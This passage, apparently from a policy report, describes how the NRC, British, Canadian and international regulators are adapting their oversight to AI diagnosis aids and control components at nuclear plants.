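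On 17 November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts whose role dates from a 1957 law. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The first AI component with real control over a reactor should count as novel, so a new plant that proposed one would probably still get a review. But an existing plant would seek approval for the same component through a licence amendment, and the rule drops the language that let the NRC refer amendments to the committee. The commissioners can still ask for a particular review. The committee also loses its regular review of the NRC's safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days.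 If its members decided that AI needed binding rules, they would have no formal way to start the process. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change and says it reflects the committee's mission.

The NRC is also changing its AI strategy. It produced plans in 2023 and September 2025, and officials told a workshop on 15 September 2026 that a "reformulated" version would follow within months (FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*). They mostly described the agency's own use of AI, such as saving inspectors' time on administrative work. On AI at plants, the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said that the agency needs to understand what a system does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. A plant could explain all of this for the diagnosis aid without mentioning the crew, so the new strategy will be better for operators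 only if it also covers what people do when the system fails.

After a presidential order of 29 September 2026, the NRC began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website. Its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so engineers looking for guidance should search for both. Calling a diagnosis display "super intelligence" could also encourage operators to trust it too much.

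### Britain, Canada and international work

British regulation sets goals. A company must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and argue that it has done so in a safety case, a structured explanation of why the plant is safe. ONR judges the safety case against its Safety Assessment Principles. Because this approach has fewer detailed instructions that assume a human technician, it has fewer gaps of the kind SwRI found. But the company has to decide what evidence about a machine-learning component would be convincing.

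The British way of controlling changes suits AI better than section 50.59 does. Under the site licence, the company grades each modification by its safety significance, usually by how much harm could follow if it were badly designed or carried out. This doesn't require an estimate of how often the AI will fail. An AI diagnostic aid would get a high grade and closer scrutiny, even with an excellent test record, because a wrong diagnosis could send a crew to the wrong procedure. An American plant could consider this potential harm in its internal reviews without waiting for a new rule.

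Canada's approach falls between guidance and regulation. The CNSC's regulatory documents contain both requirements and guidance, and the requirements bind a plant when they are part of the basis for its licence. The CNSC could therefore bind one plant to a requirement on AI without first writing a regulation for all of them. It has prepared for such decisions with a $225,000 study of AI in the industry, which ran from February 2021 to April 2023 (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission). Canadian companies already use AI for office work. Ontario Power Generation, for example, developed an assistant called ChatOPG with Microsoft.

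The NRC is also working with the French regulator ASNR and the German safety organisation GRS on AI for regulators' own use, in particular language software that sorts and analyses reports of events at plants, with experts making the judgements (NRC). The project will not set standards for control rooms, but it could help operators indirectly. Analysing thousands of reports with this software might show that crews at several plants had followed the same kind of wrong advice from AI, but only if the reports recorded what the AI had displayed.

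The IAEA cannot license a plant or order it to change anything, but its publications influence national rules. Its network for innovation at operating plants, ISOP, has a working group on AI that includes utilities, regulators and vendors. Because the network covers existing plants and those expected to start within about five years, it is a natural place to share information about AI failures across borders. For now, a company that sells the same diagnosis aid in three countries has to justify it three times. The regulators would ask different questions, and one country's review may reveal a failure that another country's rules don't cover.
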